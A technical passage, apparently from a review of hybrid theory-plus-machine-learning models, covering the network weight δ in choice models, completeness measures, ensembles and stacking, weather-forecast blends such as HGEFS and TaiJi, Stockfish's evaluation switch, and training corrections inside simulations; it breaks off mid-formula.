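The logit hybrid beat the network by 1.2 points, which is only about 20 of the 1,648 test cases. The standard error of an accuracy near 57% is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 1,648), also 1.2 points. Comparing the models on the same cases is a little more precise. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the cases, the standard error of the difference is 0.8 points, and the lead is still only about 1.5 standard errors. The hybrid's lead of 6.4 points over the logit model is far too large for chance to explain.

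Test sizes for the other two data sets are probably similar, since each has at least 5,340 observations. A fifth of that is about 1,070, which gives a standard error of roughly 1 point at 89% accuracy. The prospect-theory hybrid's 0.9-point lead over the network is therefore also within sampling error. Only the discounting hybrid beat its network by more than sampling error can explain.

Wang and colleagues also compared the values of δ on the test set, which biases the best hybrid's score upwards, because at each depth the hybrid had one score for each δ and the network had only one. If ten hybrids were all exactly as accurate as the network, and their test scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the best of them would on average score 1.9 points above the network, which is more than the observed lead of 1.2 points. The actual inflation is smaller because the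 hybrids are tested on the same cases, so their scores are correlated, but even half as much inflation would account for most of the lead.

The survey data may also make the network look better than it is. The Singapore researchers collected 1,592 answers about people's actual trips and 8,418 about hypothetical ones, more than five times as many, so most respondents probably answered several hypothetical questions. If the answers were split at random into training and test data, many people appear in both. A network that receives a person's income, education and travel times can then learn that person's habits from the training answers and use them to predict the test answers, which would not help it predict the choices of new people. A logit model has few parameters, so it is much less able to do this. Splitting the data by respondent avoids the problem.

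Results on this survey also vary between studies. In *Multitask Learning Deep Neural Networks to Combine Revealed and Stated Preference Data*, a logit model correctly predicted 53.2% of the hypothetical choices in the test set and a plain network 51.1%, reversing the ranking above. The two studies' logit models differ by 2.6 points, twice the hybrid's lead over the network. The best multitask model, a network that learns actual and hypothetical choices together, reached 58.2%, but the researchers selected its settings from 1,500 random combinations by performance on the test set. Wang and colleagues state that they cannot release the Singapore data, so outsiders cannot rerun any of these comparisons.

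### Why δ does not cap the network's influence

A weight of 0.008 seems to limit the network to less than 1% of the utility. It would do so only if the network's output had a fixed size. For any δ between 0 and 1 and any target utility V*, the network can produce the target exactly by returning

network = [V* − (1 − δ) × theory] / δ

To raise the utility of the bus by 0.8, a network with δ = 0.5 needs to return about 1.6 more than the theory does, and a network with δ = 0.01 about 80 more. The formula does not limit the network's output, so if the network is flexible enough and its weights are unconstrained, the hybrid can represent the same set of models at every δ above zero.

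The failed five-layer hybrid is evidence that networks do this. If a network adds different amounts to the utilities of the five options, the cross-entropy for a respondent can rise by at most the gap between the largest and smallest amounts. The average cross-entropy rose by 1.86, from 1.254 to 3.118, so the average gap after multiplication by 0.008 must have been at least about 1.86. Before multiplication, the largest and smallest outputs for the same respondent were therefore at least about 230 units apart on average, whereas logit utilities usually differ by a few units.

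The network can make its output much larger with only modest changes to its weights, because the scaling of each layer multiplies that of the others. Most of these networks use rectified linear units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If the units have no added constants, multiplying the weights of one layer by 5 multiplies the output by 5. To offset δ = 0.008, the output has to grow by a factor of 125, which requires scaling the weights by 5 in each of three layers, or by only 2.6 in each of five. A given δ therefore restrains a deep network less than a shallow one.

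What δ does change is the course of training. The gradient for the network's weights contains δ as a factor:

∂L/∂w = δ × (∂L/∂V) × (∂network/∂w)

With plain gradient descent, δ scales both the change in the weights at each step and the effect of that change on the utility, so the correction initially grows at δ² times its normal speed. At δ = 0.008 that is 1/15,625 of the speed of a hybrid that adds the network at full strength, and a training run of ordinary length would leave the theory almost unchanged. Adam, the most common adaptive optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, which cancels a constant factor such as δ. The weights then move at their usual speed and the utility at δ times its usual speed, or 1/125 for δ = 0.008. With either optimiser, the size of the correction at the end depends on the number of training steps, so lowering δ has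 much the same effect as reducing the step size or stopping earlier.

With a network weight of δ = 0.00001, the study's prospect-theory hybrid predicted 75.6% of the test choices correctly, against 69.2% for prospect theory alone. If the network's scores were of ordinary size, say within 10 units of each other, the network could shift the difference between the two gambles' combined scores by no more than 0.0001. That would change the prediction only where the theory rated the gambles almost exactly equal. A gain of 6.4 points would therefore require many near-ties in the test data, which is possible if the fitted theory often gives both gambles nearly the same value.

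The other explanation is that the network's raw outputs grew to tens or hundreds of thousands. Plain gradient descent could hardly achieve this, because δ = 0.00001 would slow the correction by a factor of ten billion. Adam could, because at a step size of 0.001 each weight can move by up to 5 in 5,000 steps, and with three layers of 100 units the product of such changes is more than large enough. The best values of δ in this study therefore can't be carried over to a model trained with a different optimiser. The cross-entropy would also help to tell the two explanations apart. It would hardly improve if the network only broke near-ties, because the probabilities would stay close to 50%, but it would change considerably if the outputs were large.

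A penalty on large weights makes δ restrain the network. If the loss includes λ × (sum of squared weights in the last layer), making the same correction with weight δ requires last-layer weights 1/δ times as large, which makes the penalty 1/δ² times as large. δ and λ therefore matter only through the ratio λ/δ², and δ = 0.008 with a given λ is equivalent to δ = 1 with a λ 15,625 times larger. If the penalty covers all layers, the network can spread the growth between them, and at this δ the penalty for a given correction rises by a factor of only 25 with three layers and 6.9 with five. The multitask study divides the utilities of hypothetical choices by a fitted "temperature" and reports that the weight penalties also implicitly control the scale of the utilities.

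### Does the best δ measure a theory's completeness?

The best δ was 0.008 for the logit hybrid, 0.05 for prospect theory and 0.9 for hyperbolic discounting. Wang and colleagues interpret these values as a measure of how complete each theory is, where a small δ means the theory leaves little for the network to explain. But the best δ also shifted with the depth of the network, so it cannot measure the theory alone. The scaling argument explains the shift, because extra layers make it easier for the network to offset a small δ.

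Economists have a measure without this defect. Fudenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), and *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) writes it as

completeness = [error(naive) − error(theory)] / [error(naive) − error(best possible)]

The naive model is a simple baseline such as a random guess, the theory uses its best-fitting parameters, and the best possible model is the most accurate prediction rule that the available inputs allow. A theory scores 0 if it is no better than the baseline and 1 if no model could improve on it. The score compares the theory with the best possible model because people's choices are partly random, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. A theory with an accuracy of 57% may be far from the best possible accuracy or close to it, depending on whether 95% or 60% is achievable.

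The accuracies above give a rough estimate of the share of predictable variation each theory captures, with the best hybrid in place of the best possible model and a random guess as the baseline. The logit model scores (50.6 − 20) / (57.0 − 20) = 0.83. If the other two data sets offered two options per question, prospect theory scores (69.2 − 50) / (89.2 − 50) = 0.49 and hyperbolic discounting scores 6.7 / 27.6 = 0.24. These scores rank the theories in the same order as the best δ, though the orders of three theories would match by chance one time in six. The sizes are very different, since a δ of 0.05 suggests that prospect theory is nearly complete on these data, but it captures only about half of the predictable variation.

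One weakness of completeness is that nobody knows the best possible error. Researchers use the error of the best model they have found instead, so the theory's score falls whenever someone finds a better one. The multitask study gives 0.87 for the logit model by the same calculation (53.2% against its best 58.2%), which is close to 0.83. The choice of baseline matters more. If the most popular way to travel accounted for 40% of the answers, always guessing it would be a fairer baseline, and the logit model's score would drop from 0.83 to 0.62.

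A theory's completeness score also depends on the data. According to *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, it changes with the inputs and the experiments, such as the lotteries researchers use to study attitudes to risk. For example, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that prospect theory has high completeness in predicting certainty equivalents, the sure amounts of money that people consider as good as a gamble. The 0.49 above comes from choices between options and a different set of questions.

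A theory can score high either because it is right or because it is flexible enough to fit anything. Machine-learning models generally owe their high completeness to flexibility, according to the same work. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness. Researchers measure restrictiveness by generating many artificial data sets that obey a few basic rules, fitting the model to each one, and checking how much error remains relative to the naive baseline. A model that fits every artificial data set has a restrictiveness near 0. *Theory as data compression* (2026) likewise treats the two measures as complementary. The best δ cannot distinguish a right theory from a flexible one, since a theory with dozens of free parameters would leave little for the network to do even if it described nothing real. The network part of a hybrid is highly flexible, so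 a hybrid should have a restrictiveness close to 0 unless a strong penalty limits the network.

Both δ and the original completeness score evaluate the theory after its parameters have been fitted. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) calls this fitted completeness and contrasts it with probabilistic completeness, which evaluates the theory's predictions over a distribution of parameter values. A theory with many badly fitting parameter values has a lower probabilistic score. The difference matters when a hybrid is applied to a city or river with no data to refit the theory. The theory's parameters are then a guess, and the network will still apply corrections it learned from the residuals of a well-fitted theory, whose errors were different.

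### Choosing δ

Choosing δ properly requires a validation set in addition to the data sets Wang and colleagues used for the comparison. The researcher splits the data by respondent and compares candidate values of δ only on the validation set. With only a few thousand observations, cross-validation makes better use of the data. The researcher splits the non-test respondents into five groups, trains on four and validates on the fifth, repeats this until each group has been used for validation, and averages the results.

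The candidate values of δ should include 0 and 1, so that the theory alone and the network alone are tested in the same way as the hybrids. They should be spaced by factors of about three (0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and so on) because the network's task changes with 1/δ. Cross-entropy is a better criterion than accuracy, and would have ruled out the five-layer hybrid with δ = 0.008 at once. Each candidate also needs several runs from different random starts, because a difference between two values of δ is not meaningful if it is smaller than the difference between two runs. Where several values do equally well within one standard error, the smallest is the safest choice because it limits the network's influence the most.

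The effect of a given δ depends on the optimiser, step size, number of steps, weight penalty and depth, so it makes little sense to tune δ and leave these at their defaults. One alternative is to drop δ, add the network at full strength and tune only the penalty, which keeps the theory at its full scale. By contrast, the weighted formula with δ = 0.9 shrinks the differences between the theory's utilities to a tenth of their fitted size, and the network has to relearn whatever was right about them.

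*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) takes this approach in a model of how people think scarce humanitarian aid should be shared. It combines a mixture of eight linear utilities over seven ethical criteria with a residual from a small network, whose squared weights are strongly penalized. Nowak chose a strong penalty because of the sample size. A rule of thumb in choice modelling is to have at least 50 observations per network weight, so the residual's 2,353 weights would need about 118,000 comparisons. The planned study will yield several thousand per group of respondents. By the same rule, the 6,770 Singapore answers outside the test set would support about 135 weights, while a network with three layers of 100 units has more than 20,000. The rule is crude, because the size of the weights matters more than their number, but the gap is large enough to justify a strong penalty. Nowak has so far trained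 the model only on artificial data with about 98 million usable choices, so the results don't yet show how strong the penalty should be when data are scarce.

Restricting a network's connections may work better than a general-purpose penalty. In a companion study on the Singapore survey and a public data set on train choices, Wang and colleagues built a network that computes each option's utility only from that option's own attributes, as a logit model does. It predicted 2 to 3 points better than a fully connected network, and the restriction helped more than the usual penalties and training tricks. Such a network can also serve as the neural component of a hybrid, where it would keep the driving time from affecting the correction to the bus's utility.

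When a user needs a guaranteed limit on the network's influence, the formula itself must contain one. For instance,

Vₖ = theoryₖ + c × tanh(networkₖ)

keeps every correction between −c and +c, because the function tanh always lies between −1 and 1. With c = 0.8, the network can multiply the odds between two options by at most e^1.6, or about 5, however large its weights become.

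## Averaging, switching and feeding the theory's prediction to a learner

In the designs described so far, the network is trained to correct a particular theory. Modellers can also train the theory and the network separately and combine only their predictions, or give the theory's prediction to a learner as one more input.

### Why an average can beat its members

Krogh and Vedelsby explained why averaging works in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995). Suppose model i predicts fᵢ and has weight wᵢ, where the weights are positive and sum to 1. The ensemble predicts f̄ = Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ, and for any true value y

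(f̄ − y)² = Σᵢ wᵢ (fᵢ − y)² − Σᵢ wᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²

The ensemble's squared error equals its members' weighted average squared error minus their weighted variance around the ensemble's prediction f̄. This follows from writing each member's error fᵢ − y as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), squaring it and taking the weighted average. The cross term disappears because the members' deviations from f̄ have a weighted average of zero.

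Suppose a theory predicts 10, a network predicts 14 and the truth is 11. The squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. An ensemble that averages the two predictions gives 12. Each member is 2 away from that, so the spread, measured as the average squared distance, is 4. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 5 − 4 = 1, which is much lower than the members' average but only equal to the theory's. An equal average of two models beats the better one only if their errors have opposite signs and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. Here the errors are −1 and +3, so the larger is exactly three times the smaller.

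Over many cases, the gain from blending two models depends on how strongly their errors correlate. If neither model is biased and their root-mean-square errors are 1 and 1.25, giving the weaker model a small weight helps whenever the correlation is below 1/1.25 = 0.8. With a correlation of 0.5, an 80/20 blend has an error of 0.95 and an equal blend 0.98. With a correlation of 0.9, the 80/20 blend has an error of 1.03, which is worse than the better model alone. A theory less accurate than the network can therefore still improve an ensemble if its errors aren't too strongly correlated with the network's.

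### Averaging utilities or probabilities

For choices, a modeller can average either the probabilities or the utilities. Softmax makes each model's probability proportional to exp(V), so a weighted sum of utilities gives

P(k) = P_theory(k)^(1−δ) × P_network(k)^δ / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all options. Adding utilities is thus the same as taking a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. In the earlier bus example, the logit model gave the bus 0.38 and the network gave it 0.88. With δ = 0.5, the geometric means are 0.58 for the bus and 0.27 for the car, and dividing by their sum gives the bus 0.68, as before. Averaging the probabilities directly gives 0.63.

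A similar identity to Krogh and Vedelsby's holds for the cross-entropy of a geometric mean. The ensemble's cross-entropy is the weighted average of its members' cross-entropies minus ln(1/Z), which grows as the members disagree more. If the traveller takes the bus, the members' losses are 0.97 and 0.13, with an average of 0.55. Subtracting ln(1/0.85) = 0.16 gives an ensemble loss of 0.39.

The two averages differ most when one model is confidently wrong. If the theory gives the chosen option 30% and the network gives it one in ten billion, an equal average of the probabilities is 15%, while the geometric mean is about one in 180,000 before rescaling. The cross-entropy of an average of probabilities can exceed the theory's by at most −ln(1 − δ), where δ is the network's weight, whatever the network predicts. If Wang, Mo and Zhao had averaged the probabilities in their failed five-layer hybrid,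 with the same δ of 0.008, its cross-entropy would have been at most 1.262 instead of 3.118.

An advantage of adding utilities is that the logit coefficients enter the combined utility directly. If an extra minute lowers the logit utility by 0.02, the logit part of the combined utility changes by −0.02 × (1 − δ), and the network accounts for the rest of the minute's effect. Averaging probabilities gives no such simple utility, but a planner can still split each predicted market share exactly into the theory's part and the network's.

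### Stacking

Stacking, which David Wolpert introduced in *Stacked Generalization* (1992), learns the weights from data:

1. Use cross-validation to get a prediction for each observation from models that did not see it.
2. Choose the weights that minimise the error of the combined prediction on these held-out predictions.
3. Refit every model on all the training data and combine them with those weights.

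Without step 1, a network that had memorised its training data would look perfect and get all the weight. For two models with predictions a and b, the best weight on b is Σ(y − a)(b − a) / Σ(b − a)². Suppose the theory (a) predicts 10, 20 and 30, the network (b) predicts 14, 18 and 27, and the true values are 11, 19 and 28. The formula gives the network a weight of 12/29 = 0.41. The network's average squared error is 3.7 and the theory's is 2.0, but the combination's is 0.3 because the two models err in opposite directions. Choosing δ on validation data is similar, except that a residual design requires retraining the network for each δ.

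### Pooling physics-based and AI weather forecasts

The main current example of a hybrid average is the Hybrid Global Ensemble Forecast System (HGEFS) of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which began operating in December 2025. Small errors in today's measurements grow over time, so weather services run a forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions. Each run is a member of the ensemble, and NOAA's physics-based system, GEFS, has 31 members.

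*The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes AIGEFS, the AI counterpart of GEFS. NOAA fine-tuned GraphCast, a weather network from Google DeepMind, and kept different sets of weights from training. The 31 AI members use these sets of weights and the same perturbed starting conditions as GEFS, and together they need about 9% of its computing resources. HGEFS combines the 31 physics members and the 31 AI members into one 62-member ensemble, and neither part corrects the other.

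Forecasters often score ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. For equally weighted members, it equals their average absolute error minus half the average distance between two members drawn at random with replacement. If two members forecast 10 and 14 and the true value is 11, the CRPS is 2 − 1 = 1. According to NOAA's developers, HGEFS consistently beat both GEFS and AIGEFS on a skill score based on CRPS, on the error of the ensemble mean and on how well the spread matched the error. It improved forecasts of temperature and wind near the surface and of conditions higher up.

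The launch release, reprinted in the Los Alamos Daily Post as *NOAA Deploys New AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, is slightly more cautious, claiming a lead on "most major verification metrics" without giving the size of the gains. It also describes the AI ensemble inconsistently, as both comparable to GEFS and extending forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours.

Some of the gain comes from having more members. In an ideal ensemble of M members, the expected squared error of the mean is proportional to 1 + 1/M, so going from 31 members to 62 cuts it by about 1.6%. Any larger gain has to come from differences between the two kinds of model. *Understanding Similarities and Differences…* (2025) compared GEFS with a forerunner of AIGEFS over the United States. The AI members were less spread out than the physics members until about day 10, and averaging them helped less. On many days their average was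 no better than the single AI run from unperturbed conditions. This suggests that physics members could supply some of the missing spread, but the comparison covers only one winter and one summer forecast.

Hurricanes are the main exception to the developers' results. HGEFS predicts their tracks better than GEFS does but their intensity worse. If both kinds of member make storms too weak, pooling them gives a forecast between the two that is still too weak. NOAA upgraded its single-run AI model, AIGFS, in July 2026 with a new training loss and more recent data. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) reports that the changes improve intensity forecasts and reduce blurring at longer lead times. The upgrade did not cover HGEFS.

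Since June 2026, users have been able to check the scores on public plots that compare the AI models' forecasts with observations. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026) announced the plots, and NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* repeats the claim that HGEFS beats both of its parts.

A test outside NOAA was less favourable to HGEFS. Collier (2026), in *Using Ensemble AI Models to Better Predict Ramping Events*, converted the forecasts into power output for 140 wind farms in Minnesota and Iowa. The test covered 50 days in autumn 2025 and about 100 ramps, which are changes of at least 15% of total capacity within six hours. At day 2, the average error during ramps was about 15% for GEFS and about 19% for HGEFS, which Collier ranks last of all the ensembles. HGEFS was better at warning of possible ramps, as its members' range contained the outcome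 for 92–97% of them, against 85–89% for GEFS.

HGEFS's last place is hard to reconcile with how its mean is calculated. HGEFS has equal numbers of GEFS and AIGEFS members, so its mean lies midway between theirs, and its absolute error cannot exceed the average of theirs. With GEFS at 15% and HGEFS at 19%, AIGEFS would have to be at 23% or worse, and HGEFS would not be last. Collier calibrated each ensemble separately, which changes the forecasts and may explain the discrepancy. The CRPS rankings are also inconsistent, with AIGEFS worst on one slide and HGEFS worst on another. The test is still good evidence that GEFS alone was better for ramps in that season and region, because it had the lowest error and AIGEFS made other blends worse.

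*Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly why blending works, using temperature forecasts for about 130 British sites. It blends MOGREPS-UK, the Met Office's detailed physics-based ensemble, with AIFS-CRPS, the AI ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The better model at each lead time gets 80% of the weight and the other gets 20%. The paper scores forecasts by CRPS, which adds up, over all temperature thresholds, the squared gap between the forecast probability that the temperature stays below the threshold and the outcome, which is 1 if it did and 0 if not. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity holds at every threshold, so the paper can split the blend's CRPS into the weighted average of the two models' scores minus a diversity term.

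From November 2024 to January 2025, the blend beat the better of its two models at every lead time from one to five days. The AI ensemble was the better model only at day five. Sop Nkuiate's group chose the better model using the same months as the test, which slightly favours the blend, but the ranking changed only once. Blending MOGREPS-UK with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble also improved on MOGREPS-UK alone. Both blends beat a blend of ECMWF's physics and AI ensembles, whose errors were too similar. The gain therefore depends on how much the models' errors differ, and mixing physics with AI is only one way to get different errors.

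An earlier study using the same Met Office software, *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025), added a single AI forecast to a blend of physics-based models. This improved the blend even where the AI forecast was less accurate.

### Weights that change with the weather

A fixed weight can't account for each model being better in some places and situations. *TaiJi* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2026) trains a small network to choose the weights for each point on the map and each lead time. The network receives the initial state of the atmosphere and the forecasts of five models: the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and two physics-based forecasts from ECMWF. It outputs the weights and a learned residual, which is added as a correction. Training took about eight hours on two consumer graphics cards.

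On data from 2020, TaiJi had lower errors than all five models for nearly every variable and lead time up to 10 days. For tropical cyclones, a version that combines storm tracks had errors about 10% lower than an equal-weight average at 36 hours. The best possible combiner can never be worse on average than its best member, because it could give that member all the weight. A combiner trained on limited data has no such guarantee, so the test results matter more. The physics-based forecasts were at some disadvantage at short range, because the study checked all the models against ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, rather than the physics model's own analysis.

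TaiJi's weights can be inspected. It gave more weight to GraphCast at short range, and at longer range to the physics-based ensemble mean at high latitudes and FuXi in the tropics. For winds, the weights rose for AI models in the summer hemisphere and for physics models in the winter hemisphere. The researchers suggest that the physics equations capture the large-scale flow at high latitudes well, while AI models handle tropical storms better. However, when two members give nearly the same forecast, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the result, so a weight is not a reliable measure of how good a model is.

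Averaging leaves the theory's parameters and equations intact, and users can still look at its forecast separately. But the combined forecast may not obey the theory's rules. If a hydrologist averages the river flow predicted by a bucket model and an LSTM, the bucket model still conserves water, but the averaged flow no longer matches what the bucket releases.

### Switching between models in Stockfish

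A switching rule uses one model's prediction for each case and ignores the other's. The chess engine Stockfish used such a rule from 2020 to 2023. A chess engine searches through millions of possible positions and scores each one with an evaluation function. Stockfish's developers had spent years refining a handcrafted function that added up terms for features such as the pieces on the board, king safety and pawn structure. The engine could print the value of each term.

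In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network called an NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", a type Yu Nasu had invented for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update the first layer's result instead of recomputing it from scratch, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. The network made Stockfish stronger by roughly 80 points on the Elo rating scale, which corresponds to an expected score of about 61% against the version without it.

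The handcrafted function was less accurate than the network but faster, which let the engine search more positions. The developers therefore kept it for positions in which one side had a large advantage in pieces, where a rough score was usually enough. If the handcrafted score was still close to even, the engine also ran the network.

The developers removed the handcrafted function in July 2023. It made up about a quarter of the engine's code, but in their tests it contributed only about 2 Elo points, equivalent to a score of 50.3%. They expected even this gain to shrink in longer games, where speed matters less. They had also hoped that the old code would supply useful inputs to the network, but it had not. In early 2024 they added a second, smaller network for lopsided positions, which could provide the speed that had been the handcrafted function's remaining advantage.

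A switch keeps the theory fully interpretable wherever the theory is in use. In Stockfish, however, the theory handled nearly decided positions, where players least need an explanation. A switch can also make predictions jump at the boundary. If a river model uses the bucket below 20 millimetres of daily rain and a network above it, the predicted flow may change abruptly between 19.9 and 20.1 millimetres. Gradual weights like TaiJi's can avoid this, but then every forecast depends on several models.

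### Physics-guided neural networks

A learner can also take the theory's prediction as an input, next to the ordinary data:

prediction = network(x, theory(x); w)

If the bucket model predicts 4.5 millimetres and the reservoir is holding water back, the network can learn to output 2 millimetres. Depending on conditions, it can add to the theory's prediction, scale it or ignore it.

Karpatne and colleagues used this design in *Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)* (2017) to predict water temperature at different depths in lakes. Their network receives weather data, depth and the output of a physics-based lake simulation. They also add a physical rule to the training loss. Water is densest at about 4 °C, and denser water sinks, so density should never decrease with depth. The loss is

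L = average squared error + λ × (size of the weights) + λ_phys × average of max(0, density above − density below)

For example, if the network predicts 10 °C at 5 metres and 12 °C at 6 metres, it puts water with a density of 999.5 kilograms per cubic metre below denser water at 999.7. The penalty for this pair is 0.2, and it pushes the network towards a colder prediction at 6 metres. The penalty uses only predictions, so it also works at depths and on dates without temperature measurements. It makes violations less likely but does not rule them out.

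*Enhanced predictive skills in physically-consistent way* (Bhasme, Vagadiya and Bhatia, 2021) describes a version of this design for river forecasting, in which Lu and colleagues gave an LSTM both weather data and the river flow simulated by a physics-based model. They aimed to improve predictions under conditions unlike the training data. Bhasme and colleagues object that such studies show gains in accuracy but have not explored whether the hybrid is more interpretable or gets intermediate quantities, such as evaporation, right.

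Their own model therefore uses more of the theory than just its final output. It builds on the abcd model, a monthly water-balance model with a soil store, a groundwater store and four parameters. One learner predicts evapotranspiration (the water that evaporates or passes through plants) from rain, the previous month's soil moisture and the potential evapotranspiration. Another predicts river flow from the predicted evapotranspiration, the rain and the water in the two stores. The learners replace the abcd model's fixed formulas but keep the order of its steps. On India's Narmada River, the hybrid predicted both flow and evapotranspiration better than the abcd model or machine learning alone. A hydrologist can check the hybrid's evapotranspiration against measurements and test whether the water balances over a year, but the four parameters no longer describe how the model gets from rain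 to river flow.

### BEAST-GB

Plonsky and colleagues applied the same idea to risky choices in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025). Their theory, BEAST ("best estimate and sampling tools"), assumes that people consider an option's expected value but also imagine a few possible outcomes. In simplified form, a person prefers option A to option B when

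[EV(A) − EV(B)] + [S(A) − S(B)] + noise > 0

where EV is the person's best estimate of the expected value and S is the average of the imagined outcomes. People can imagine outcomes in four ways. They can draw them with the stated probabilities, treat all outcomes as equally likely, focus on the worst outcome, or consider only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss.

In a choice between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4, the gamble has the higher expected value, $3.20, and draws with the stated probabilities favour it on average. But the gamble is worth $2 if its outcomes are treated as equally likely, its worst outcome is $0, and it is less likely to bring a gain. Three of the four ways therefore favour the sure $3, which most people choose in experiments. BEAST simulates many such decision makers and predicts the share who choose each option.

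BEAST-GB gives this predicted share to gradient-boosted decision trees. The trees also receive the payoffs and probabilities, simple summaries such as the difference in expected value, and features based on BEAST's psychological ideas, so they can learn which kinds of gamble BEAST predicts poorly.

BEAST-GB won CPC18, a 2018 competition in which entrants fitted models to people's choices in 210 problems and predicted the choice rates in 60 new ones. It also beat neural networks on a data set of nearly 10,000 problems. In a collection of earlier experiments where BEAST alone did poorly, BEAST-GB predicted better than dozens of behavioural models. A theory that predicts poorly on its own can therefore still be a useful input, much as a mediocre model can improve an average.

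Feeding the theory's prediction to a learner preserves the least of the theory's interpretability. In a residual hybrid, a user can separate each prediction into the theory's part and the correction. In BEAST-GB, the theory's output passes through hundreds of trees, so a higher BEAST prediction may raise the final prediction for one gamble and lower it for another. Researchers can measure how much the trees rely on BEAST's prediction, but that does not explain an individual prediction. They can still learn from the hybrid, as Plonsky and colleagues did when they used BEAST-GB to refine BEAST.

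Trees also extrapolate poorly, even when the theory does not. A tree splits its inputs at thresholds learned from the training data, so every value beyond the highest threshold gets the same output. Suppose a hydrologist trains a boosted-tree model with a bucket model's predictions as an input, and none of those predictions exceeds 50 millimetres a day. If the bucket model then predicts 80 millimetres for an extreme flood, the trees give the same output as they would for 50. If the trees instead predict the residual and the hydrologist adds it to the bucket model's 80 millimetres, only the correction is the same as it would be at 50.

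## Corrections inside a simulation

Many theory models are simulations, which compute the next state of a river, an atmosphere or a reactor from the current one and repeat this over many steps. A network can correct the output of such a simulation without changing how it runs. The iron-plate model of Gorpinich and colleagues works this way: it adds a correction to the simulated temperatures and passes nothing back. Alternatively, the network can correct the rate of change:

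dx/dt = theory(x; θ) + network(x; w)

Here x is the state of the system, such as the water in a catchment or the wind and temperature at every point of a grid. The simulator moves forward in small steps of length Δt,

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt × [theory(x(t)) + network(x(t))]

and each corrected state becomes the starting point of the next step.

Suppose the bucket with k = 20 also loses 1% of its stored water to deep rock every day, and the theory has no term for this. Starting from 100 millimetres without rain, the theory predicts a river flow of 1.07 millimetres after 30 days, but the true flow is 0.78. A network that corrects only the predicted flow has to learn a gap that starts at zero, reaches 0.34 millimetres around day 18, then shrinks, and restarts with every storm. A network inside the simulation only has to learn to remove 1% of the stored water each day, which corrects the storage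 as well as the flow. But its mistakes also feed into every later step.

### Universal differential equations

*Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning* (Rackauckas et al., 2020) gives this kind of hybrid a general form. In a universal differential equation, a universal approximator, which is a family of functions flexible enough to imitate almost any relation, supplies all or part of the right-hand side. With many inputs, the approximator is usually a neural network. The network can replace a whole term, supply a coefficient or add a correction to the rate, as above. Physical knowledge stays in the equation, which a numerical solver still solves, whereas the density penalty in the lake model puts that knowledge into the training loss.

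*Scalable Artificial Intelligence for Science* (2024) gives the example of a substance that spreads and reacts along a line. One network learns the spreading and another learns the reaction, for a specific geometry with fixed conditions at the ends. A researcher can also search for a short formula that reproduces what a trained network does. In the original study, this recovered the missing equations better than applying the same search to the whole system at once.

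Modellers usually train the theory and the network together, so the network can again learn effects that the theory should explain, unless training keeps the network's contribution small. Schmid, Fernandes del Pozo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Uncertainty Quantification in Universal Differential Equations*, argue that the reliability of such models depends on rigorous estimates of the uncertainty in their parameters and predictions.

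### One-step training and compounding errors

The simplest way to train the network is offline, without running the hybrid. The researcher takes pairs of successive states from measurements or from a more detailed simulation and computes the rate that the theory misses,

target = [x(t + Δt) − x(t)] / Δt − theory(x(t))

and then fits the network to these targets by ordinary regression. This is sequential training applied to rates of change. It is fast and works with any simulator, but a small error in one step can become a large one over many steps.

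Suppose a sea is 1 °C warmer than normal and the excess shrinks by 1% per step, so the true multiplier is 0.99. One hybrid has learned a multiplier of 0.97 and another 1.01. Both are wrong by 0.02 °C after one step, so one-step training rates them as equally good. Over longer runs they behave very differently:

| Steps | True excess (°C) | Hybrid with 0.97 | Hybrid with 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
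| 100 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 2.70 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 145 |

The hybrid with 0.97 returns to normal too quickly, while the one with 1.01 becomes unstable. A third hybrid might have the right multiplier but add 0.02 °C at every step. It would remain stable but drift until it was 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2 °C too warm. Drift also carries a simulation into states absent from the training data, where the network's output can be far worse than its one-step error suggests.

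Offline training can still produce stable models. Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (*From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, 2026) put a machine-learning scheme for cloud microphysics, the formation and growth of droplets and ice inside clouds, into the Earth system model ICON. They trained it on detailed global simulations, and the combined model ran stably for a simulated decade. They needed physical constraints and repeated tests inside the full model to achieve this, confirming that strong offline performance was not sufficient. The new scheme removes several hand-tuned parameters but has not yet reduced ICON's average biases.

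### Training through the simulation

Online training runs the hybrid for T steps from a known state and compares the whole trajectory with the reference. For a single variable, the loss is

L(w) = (1/T) Σₜ [xₜ(w) − xₜ(reference)]²

In the example above, the 100-step errors are 0.32 °C for the multiplier 0.97 and 2.34 °C for 1.01, so this loss strongly favours the stable hybrid. With aₖ as the network's output at step k, the gradient is

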